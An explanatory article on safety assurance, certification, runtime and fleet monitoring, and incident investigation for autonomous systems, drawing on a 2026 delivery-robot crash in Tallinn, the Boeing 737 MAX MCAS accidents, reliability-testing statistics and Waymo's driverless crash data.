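# Safety assurance and incident investigation for autonomous systems

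## What are safety assurance and incident investigation?

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system will be acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers do most of it before anyone depends on the system. Incident investigation is the inquiry, after an accident or near miss, into what happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat. Two other methods come between assurance and investigation: certification, in which an authority or independent body formally decides that a design meets set requirements, and monitoring of the system while it runs.

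All of these now apply to autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, drones, underwater vehicles and service robots. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues describe such machines as working for long periods without human intervention, perceiving their surroundings and adapting to changes. Sensors feed an internal model of the surroundings, which the software uses to plan and act. Both the sensing and the deciding usually rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit software to examples instead of writing out each rule, and the resulting behaviour is hard to predict. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a workshop of 30 participants, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) conclude that the assurance of autonomous systems remains unresolved. If so, some of the knowledge needed to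 make these systems safe has to come from operation and accidents, and the practical dispute is over how much.

A crash involving a small delivery robot shows how the methods differ. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, the robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus and the robot collided, and standing passengers fell. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) gives the transport company's account of the crash. Starship Technologies developed and operated the robot, which made deliveries for Bolt.

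### Hazards, accidents and near misses

*Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes a short glossary, which the web page *Understanding the language of investigation* (2022) reproduces. The glossary defines a hazard as the potential to cause harm to people, property or the environment. The hazard in Tallinn was a robot in the roadway while vehicles had right of way, and it existed long before 26 October. It led indirectly to injuries inside the bus, which an analyst who had listed only "robot hits pedestrian" and "car hits robot" would have missed.

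Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet of robots makes 10,000 road crossings a day and misreads a red signal once in 100,000 crossings. On average, a robot then enters the road on red every ten days. If one in fifty of those entries forces a vehicle to brake hard, that happens about once every 500 days. The same error carries far less risk on an empty side street than on a bus route at rush hour.

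HSE's glossary defines an accident as "an event that results in injury or ill health". A near miss is an event that does no harm but could have caused injury or ill health. The glossary also defines an undesired circumstance, which is a set of conditions that could lead to injury, before any event has taken place. A junction where a bright advertisement stands close to a traffic signal might be one. Whether an event is an accident or a near miss depends on its outcome, which is sometimes a matter of luck. In April 2020 another delivery robot in Tallinn struck the wheel of a turning bus, and nobody was hurt, as Daily Baltic also reports. Under HSE's definitions, that collision was not an accident, and it was a near miss if it did no other harm.

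An operational design domain, which matters for every method, is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which designers intend a system to work. For a delivery robot, it might cover pavements and signalled crossings in one city, by day and by night, but not in heavy snow. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that experts regard the poor specification of these domains, and their inconsistency across industry, as a critical problem. The Tallinn crossing suggests why. A domain that includes "signalled crossings at night" leaves it unclear whether anyone meant the robot to cope with a lit advertisement next to the signal.

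### The methods in order of time

| Stage | Method | Question | Who does it | Main evidence | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Safety assurance | Will the system be acceptably safe in its stated use? | Manufacturer, sometimes with outside assessors | Hazard analysis, tests, simulation, proofs | The design and its operational design domain |
| Approval | Certification | Does the design meet set requirements? | Authority or independent body | The manufacturer's documents, inspections, tests | Whether and where the system may operate |
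| Operation | Runtime monitoring | Is this unit in trouble now? | A component in the system | Live inputs, internal state, outputs | The unit's next action |
| Operation | Fleet monitoring | What hazards and trends appear across all units? | Operator, sometimes a regulator | Logs and reports from every unit | Software, routes, limits on use |
| After an incident | Incident investigation | What happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat? | The company or an independent public body | Recordings, physical traces, witnesses, design records | Designs, procedures and rules, sometimes across an industry |

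The stages overlap. Assurance in particular continues after launch, because a new software version or a new city can undo the earlier evidence.

At the design stage, engineers would first list the ways a robot could end up in the road on a red signal. It could misread the pedestrian signal, read the signal meant for cars, or lose sight of both. They would turn these into requirements, such as that the robot must wait at the kerb unless it has recognised the correct signal as green and found no vehicle approaching. Then they would test the requirements on recorded images, in simulation and on closed streets. Farrell and colleagues describe a project of this kind for drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning. Its engineers listed hazards ranging from flying too close to a surface to causing an explosion, derived safety requirements from them, and used laboratory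 experiments and simulation to check that a drone could retrace its path and land after a failure. Another of their cases, a robotic arm for catching space debris, had 20 requirements. Some looked satisfactory in simulation, but trials on a physical testbed exposed hardware limitations that affected them.

The accuracy of learned software is not enough to show that an autonomous system is safe. Troubitsyna and colleagues stress that safety is a property of the whole system. A robot whose software reads traffic signals correctly 99.9 per cent of the time could be safe if it also checks for traffic, but dangerous if it relies on the signal alone.

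Certification adds a decision by an outside authority, which could examine the robot maker's evidence and refuse approval, or allow the robot only at crossings with slow traffic. Some sectors instead rely on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and the regulator may check later. Both approaches can miss problems that the requirements don't cover. If no requirement mentions illuminated advertising, for example, a robot can pass every check and still mistake an advertisement for a signal.

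Once the robot is on the street, a runtime monitor checks its inputs, state or outputs and can trigger a safe response. For example, it might hold the robot at the kerb when the robot's reading of the signal is unstable, or when a second sensor detects a moving vehicle. The monitor acts within moments, on one robot, and only when there is some sign that something is going wrong. In March 2026, a robot from another company, Serve Robotics, drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*, the company said all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass. If so, a monitor that relied on those sensors would have had no sign of the glass either.

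Fleet monitoring works on a slower cycle. An operator who collects logs from every robot might notice that their readings of the signal at one junction keep changing after dark, and route the fleet away from that junction before anyone gets hurt.

Investigation comes last, and HSE divides it into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, identifying risk control measures, and drawing up and carrying out an action plan. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) reports that the information in the Tallinn case included footage from a camera on the bus. It also included the robot's telemetry, the data it records and transmits about its movements. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that Starship attributed the misreading to night-time lighting,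 an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. The company routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

This last step depends on choices that the designers made much earlier. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that collecting data to explain a safety-critical incident is likely to be very different from collecting it for everyday engineering. Average error rates may be enough for a development team, but an investigator wants the exact images that this robot's camera took in the seconds before it left the kerb. Nobody can recover those images if the robot never stored them.

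### Predicting safety and explaining an accident

Assurance and investigation involve reasoning in opposite directions. An assurance claim is a prediction about many situations, such as that the robot, over all the crossings in its operational design domain, will enter in front of a moving vehicle less often than a stated limit. Nobody can test all those crossings beforehand, so the evidence comes from a sample or a model, and the claim holds only as far as the sample or model resembles what the robot will later meet. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the situations that developers and simulators have not yet modelled "edge cases" and says that the unstructured environment of a city makes them very hard to predict.

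An investigator, by contrast, starts with a single event whose outcome is known and reasons back to its causes. A causal explanation includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise, in this case that the robot would have waited if the advertisement had been switched off. Investigators can test that claim by running the stored images through the same software with the bright panel masked, or by sending a robot back to the junction at the same hour with the road closed.

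Investigators then have to generalise from a single event. The narrowest lesson from Tallinn is that robots should avoid this junction, and Starship acted on that lesson by rerouting its robots. A wider lesson covers every junction where a lit panel stands near a signal, and a still wider one covers any light that the software could mistake for a green signal. The broadest is that a robot should never enter a road based on a signal alone. A wider lesson would prevent more accidents if it is right, but what happened on 26 October gives it less support.

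A single accident shows investigators that a design can lead to harm, which refutes a claim that such an accident could never happen. It is little evidence of how often such accidents happen, so a claim of "less than once in ten million crossings" can still be true after one failure. Frequency figures, in turn, don't explain why an accident happened. Two days after the Serve crash, a robot from a third company, Coco Robotics, broke another Chicago bus shelter. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, Coco said this was the first such collision in more than one million miles of deliveries. That figure is useful for estimating how rare these collisions are, but Coco opened an internal investigation to find out why this one happened.

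When an investigation recommends a remedy, the remedy itself needs safety assurance. After its own crash, Serve changed how its robots operate near bus shelters and updated their perception software and hardware. The claim that the new robots will detect glass is a prediction about many future situations, so it needs the same sort of evidence as the original design did.

### Near misses and fleet data

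In the invented fleet above, a robot enters the road on red every ten days and forces a vehicle to brake hard every 500 days. For each hard-braking event, there are 49 entries in which the robot reaches the far pavement and no vehicle has to brake hard. An investigator could learn most of what they would want to know about the serious event from the other 49, which involve the same signal, lighting and misreading but no bus.

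Near-miss analysis applies the investigator's method to such events. The analyst still explains a particular occurrence from its traces, but before anyone has been injured. These events are hard to find. Police and reporters will look into an accident that injures nine passengers, but a robot that crosses an empty road on red may leave no trace outside its own log, and its software may have recorded the signal as green. Someone has to notice the mismatch, perhaps by comparing the robot's log with the city's record of the signal timings.

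Fleet monitoring is closer to assurance. It measures the rate of events across all units, which the operator can compare with the rate the assurance claim predicted. If engineers argued before launch that robots would misread a signal once in 100,000 crossings and the logged rate is one in 5,000, the argument was wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. Safety engineers distinguish lagging measures, such as injuries, from leading ones, such as red-light entries, which can give earlier warning. Troubitsyna and colleagues want such field data fed back into the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for as long as the system operates.

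Both methods are needed because counting red-light entries shows where to look, while explaining one entry shows what to look for in the logs.

### Learning and blame

Aviation separates the question of who is to blame for an accident from the safety investigation. *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard on accident investigation from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any judicial or administrative proceedings about blame to be separate from the safety investigation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) sets the same aim for its member states.

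One reason for the separation is candour, because an engineer who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to say little. Another is that the two inquiries have different aims. A court decides whether someone breached a duty and can stop there, while a safety investigator also examines factors that broke no rule, such as the position of an advertisement.

In the Tallinn case, questions of liability became mixed with questions of cause. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported for the broadcaster ERR that the robot left before the police arrived. The transport company said that leaving the scene might be an offence. Starship replied that its telemetry showed the robot in a safe spot beside the road, where it stayed for several minutes. That dispute could matter a good deal for liability, but it explains almost nothing about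 why the robot mistook a red light for green. What a robot should do after a collision is still a hazard worth studying separately. Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, spoke of "many lessons to be learned", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*. But Starship drew those lessons itself, although it might have to pay for the accident. The Machine Record lists only press reports for the case, with no document from a regulator or court, so outsiders have little with which to check Starship's explanation.

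Lawsuits can also reveal facts, though their purpose is redress. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) describes a cyclist in Jersey City who sued after a delivery robot pulled into the street in front of him and left him with a broken shoulder and a head injury.

Road crashes in the United States can lead to another kind of inquiry. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The regulator can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB),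 an independent agency that investigates accidents, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The NTSB can examine any cause of a crash, including the layout of the street and the conduct of the regulator, and issue recommendations, but it cannot enforce them.

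## How does aviation combine certification, monitoring and investigation?

In commercial aviation, a single regulator usually oversees an aircraft type from design to retirement. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves designs, supervises factories and airlines, and orders changes when a fault appears in service. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents.

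### Severity and allowed probability

Certification starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which the manufacturer's engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft, such as pitch control, failed or acted when it should not. They grade each failure condition by the severity of its effect, and the grade determines how often the condition is allowed to occur. The probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The design assurance levels, which set how rigorously engineers must develop a component, come from industry standards that the FAA accepts.

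| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Usual design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in crew workload | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
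| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The rules also require that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophic one, however reliable the part. Manufacturers therefore duplicate critical equipment, and the risk then depends on whether the duplicates fail independently. As an invented example, suppose each of two control channels fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, well within the limit. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both channels, they fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times too often. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, describe an airliner with four generator control units close together in its belly, all of which were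 ruined when a galley sink above them overflowed.

A hidden failure is more likely to be present when a crew needs the part if checks are far apart. If a backup valve fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours, the average chance that it has already failed when needed is about 1 in 2,000 with a check every 100 hours, and about 1 in 20 with a check every 10,000 hours. One method the FAA accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks to no more than 1 in 1,000. The design-stage calculation then gives the airline a maintenance task, which for this valve is a check at least every 100 hours.

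Software does not wear out at a measurable rate, and complex software has too many states to test exhaustively. So the FAA accepts evidence of disciplined development instead of a failure probability, with more checking at level A than at level C. The usual software standard, DO-178C, is poorly suited to machine learning.

The figure of one in a billion came from rough estimates and a simplifying assumption. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that 10 per cent of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore set a target of one per ten million flight hours for all such causes together. Analysing every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, or one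 per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the number because the results in service have been acceptable, but it warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

Nobody could confirm such a figure by flying. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's commercial jets have logged 1,969 million flight hours since 1959. If every one of those jets had had a failure condition exactly at the limit, it would have occurred about twice in total.

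The calculation treats pilots differently from equipment because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If an alert is recognisable and the required response does not overload the crew, the analyst may assume that the crew responds correctly. The calculation then leaves out the chance of crew error, so it relies on the engineers having judged the alert and the workload correctly.

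### Evidence from ordinary flights

Once an aircraft is in service, airlines can compare these predictions with what happens. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, by the aviation researcher Higgins, describes how analysts who once opened the recorder only after a crash now examine its data from every flight. They can find, for example, that approaches to one runway are becoming faster and less well aligned, before a landing accident happens there.

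The data may not explain why, but a pilot's report might add that controllers often change the runway late, leaving little time to slow down. To encourage candid reports, aviation has reporting schemes that are confidential and largely free of punishment. In the United States, NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, has run one since 1976 and removes names before passing reports on. Since 1997 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of industry, labour and government bodies, has pooled such information to look for hazards that a single airline would see too rarely to recognise.

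A safety management system makes somebody responsible for acting on the findings from certification, monitoring and investigation. It requires a company to look for hazards, decide what to do about them and check whether the remedy worked. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended this requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and manufacturers.

If a fault is dangerous and likely to exist on other aircraft of the same design, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive. This is a legally binding order to inspect, modify or ground the aircraft, or to change how crews fly it. The regulator can issue an emergency directive before an investigation is finished, and it can take effect within days.

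### From a crash to a changed rule

Under Annex 13, the state where an accident happens leads the investigation. The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each send an accredited representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. Other states can also help, as Australia's investigators did when they joined the Indonesian inquiry into the 2018 crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX off Indonesia (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). McCormick and colleagues regard aviation's openness as unusual because official reports routinely publish recorder data that a manufacturer might prefer to keep private.

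The investigating state should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. But IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that states had completed only 63 per cent of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations. The share was 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19 per cent in Africa.

Investigators can only recommend changes, and regulators can take a long time to act on them, as the history of one American rule shows. On 8 September 1994, a USAir Boeing 737 approaching Pittsburgh rolled over and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people on board. In 1999, the NTSB concluded that the rudder had swung to its limit, most likely because a jammed valve made it move opposite to the pilots' command. The NTSB asked the FAA to ensure that future airliners had a reliably redundant rudder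 system. It also asked for proof that these airliners could keep flying and land after a flight control jammed at any possible position, unless such a jam was extremely improbable.

In 2002, the FAA issued a directive requiring a redesigned rudder control system on 737s already flying. The general rule for new designs took far longer, as the final rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), describes. Advisory groups recommended changes but disagreed about how to treat hidden failures, so in 2006 the FAA asked a new group for consistent criteria. That group reported in 2010, European regulators adopted its criteria in 2020, and the FAA proposed its own version in 2022. The revised requirements for flight controls, which address the NTSB's 1999 recommendations, took effect in September 2024, thirty years after the crash.

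### How safe flying has become

IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one for every 760,000 flights. Eight were fatal. For the same year, ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports 85 accidents, four of them fatal, and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports three fatal accidents. The totals differ because the organizations use different definitions. Airbus covers only larger Western-built jets and a few others, while IATA includes turboprops. Airbus and Boeing also exclude the year's deadliest accident, the Air India 787 crash that killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet determined its cause.

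Fatal accidents are so rare that a single year's figures mean little, but the long-run trend is much clearer. IATA puts the rate at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016. A study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, reported by MIT News, covers a longer period and found that the risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving every decade.

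The cause of the decline is much harder to establish. Airbus makes the best case that aircraft design was responsible, using figures that compare generations of jets. Fatal crashes in which an aircraft under control hit terrain were 87 per cent less frequent per flight in the third generation than in the second. The third generation introduced navigation displays and, later, terrain warnings. In the fourth generation, computers began to keep aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude, and fatal losses of control in flight were 91 per cent rarer than in the third. Each improvement was in the kind of accident the new equipment was meant to prevent, which makes coincidence less plausible.

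But these averages cover 1958 to 2025, and crew training, regulation and safety management changed over the same period, as Airbus acknowledges. Limiting the comparison to the last ten years reduces that problem and gives 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for the fourth generation and 0.14 for the third. This comparison still does not isolate the effect of technology. All three of the fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation aircraft, but two were freighters more than 30 years old and the other was a regional jet that collided with an army helicopter. Better protection against loss of control would not have prevented that collision. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

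Regional figures suggest that aircraft design only partly explains accident rates. Airlines around the world fly many of the same certified types, yet IATA's accident rate for jets over 2021–2025 is 5.37 per million flights for African carriers and 0.98 worldwide. Differences in maintenance, training, airports, fleet age and government oversight could all contribute. Regions that complete more of their investigations aren't always safer either. The Commonwealth of Independent States completed a larger share of its reports than any other region, but its carriers had an overall accident rate of 2.26 per million flights, compared with 1.27 worldwide.

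Barnett credits a combination of technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB, without dividing the credit among them. Assigning each a share does not seem justified, because the methods changed together and influenced one another. For example, investigators might identify a hazard, a manufacturer might design a warning for it, and an airline might train its crews to use the warning.

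### Foresight or accumulated accidents?

The history of aviation mostly supports the view that its safety record comes from rules based on past accidents, rather than from the proof of safety that regulators demand before a passenger boards. McCormick and colleagues say that the modern approach succeeded "in large part by incorporating lessons from experience", and they trace the analysis of common causes to cases where redundant systems had failed together. Even the probability targets began with an estimate of how often aircraft were already crashing.

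Still, certification can apply lessons from past accidents to a new design before it has an accident to investigate. Boeing's summary shows no hull loss, meaning an aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair, for the Airbus A380 or A220 through 2025. This is modest evidence because there are fairly few of these aircraft, but many of the requirements they had to meet came from accidents to older aircraft. Certification works best where a new aircraft can fail in familiar ways. It is weaker where a new function rests on an old, untested assumption, as happened with the 737 MAX.

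### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines add lift that makes the nose easier to raise. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

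AirInsight, quoting the final report of KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, says that during development Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it took its reading from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major". That class allowed a probability of about one in 100,000 flight hours, allowed a single failure to be the cause, and required less rigorous analysis than a higher class. According to AirlineRatings, which also quotes KNKT, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed in a simulator, or repeated false activations. The classification depended on the pilots, who Boeing assumed would respond within three seconds, as FAA guidance allowed,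 but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden reliance on one sensor, however reliable.

The FAA delegated much of the MAX certification work to Boeing, including work on MCAS. It did so under Organization Designation Authorization, a scheme that lets a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The panel did not object to delegation if there was enough oversight. KNKT also criticised the FAA's oversight and found that Boeing had not submitted required documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion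 Air crash* (2019).

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a MAX with a newly fitted angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, but the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely in Jakarta. This near miss was a chance to fix the fault before anyone died. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a short summary of the inquiry, says that the crew's defect entry was incomplete and that nobody fixed the fault. The next morning another crew lost control of the same aircraft after take-off, and all 189 people on board died.

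Investigators and regulators quickly learned the outline of what had happened. Within ten days of the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to respond if a faulty sensor caused repeated nose-down movements. In late November the flight recorder showed an automatic system pushing the nose down as the pilots fought it, although an Indonesian investigator said it was too early to conclude that this had contributed to the crash, as DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018) reports. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

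The investigator's caution was reasonable, since a causal finding has to survive scrutiny. But the FAA had to decide whether it was safe to wait, and it again relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond in time. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. That crew did switch off the electric motor, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days.

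According to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, the final Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, assumptions about pilots, maintenance and the crew's actions. KNKT recommended that Boeing design for a wider range of pilots, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors, acted only once for each high-angle event and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator.

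The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened control over delegated employees and required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems. The act also required the FAA to have applicants clearly document failure modes and pilot response times, and the 2024 guidance on safety assessment implements that requirement.

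The NTSB had made a similar recommendation in 2014, before the MAX entered service, after a nonfatal battery fire on a parked 787. It asked the FAA to give its engineers written guidance and training so that manufacturers would identify and justify the assumptions behind new technology. The FAA published that guidance in August 2024. Under it, manufacturers must check that crews will recognise an alert and can act in time, using simulator or flight tests where the situation is complex. Once a design passes those checks, the analyst may still assume that the crew responds correctly.

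## Can tests or proofs show before deployment that a system is safe enough?

Testing can show before deployment that a system meets a modest safety target. The targets for aircraft and cars are mostly too strict to confirm this way, because their worst failures are so rare that even a long test without one proves little.

### How much failure-free testing is enough

Suppose that a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). If testers see no failures, they can work out which failure rates would have made such a clean record unlikely. Taking "unlikely" to mean a 5 per cent chance gives:

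e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t

After 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, the 95 per cent upper bound on a system's failure rate is about one failure in 333 hours. To lower that bound to one failure in a billion hours, aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure, testers need about three billion failure-free hours, more than the world's commercial jets have ever flown. If the system fails once during the test, they need about 4.7 billion hours.

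In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear if a laboratory ran one copy, and would still take 114 years if it ran 10,000 copies at once.

Predicting reliability from debugging can also require impractically long testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate as engineers remove bugs, and predicts the rate after the latest repair. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about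 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

Testing faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program receiving one input a month could pass testing in 16 days if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way would save little time.

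Redundancy could make failures much rarer, but testing can't confirm this at the level that aviation requires. Separate teams could write three versions of a program, with a voting system that accepts the majority answer. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, but if they tend to fail on the same inputs, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. Across a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers can detect such overlap when failures are common, but if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

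### How little a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one in two, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

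Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that few engineers know so little about their own product, so they also worked backwards from a conclusion to the prior belief that would justify it. In one of their examples, an observer has seen 1,000 failure-free hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million more. To justify that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance of lasting a million hours at 46 per cent before the test, which means the test raised it by only four percentage points.

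The result still allows for highly reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But it is difficult to know beforehand that a particular product will do so well. They criticized aviation's reliance on evidence of disciplined development, because such evidence could not show that software was reliable enough.

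They also suggested designing the surroundings so that the software need not be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. A laboratory can test software to that standard, since the bound derived above requires about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure.

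### Matching human drivers

Cars have an easier target because they are judged against human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the failure-free calculation to that benchmark. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

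Less severe outcomes are more common, so testing for them takes much less driving. The figure was 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers is harder than showing that they are as safe, because testers have to observe enough events to tell two similar rates apart. If driverless cars caused 20 per cent fewer deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it.

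Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before launch by test driving alone. That conclusion still holds for deaths. For injuries, one company has now driven far more miles than their calculation required, but it drove most of them while carrying passengers.

### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver on surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below are calculated from the company's published percentage reductions relative to human drivers and the number of crashes avoided. The intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events, and assume that the human crash rate is known exactly. Waymo uses similar methods for its own intervals.

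| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and counts them regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall to about 700, and the reduction would still be 74 per cent. The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes,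 but with three more the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

Some of the difference might come from comparing new cars with an ageing human-driven fleet. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with the company. It found 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Some of the difference might also arise because robotaxis sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to hurt. But airbags deploy in empty Waymo cars too, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

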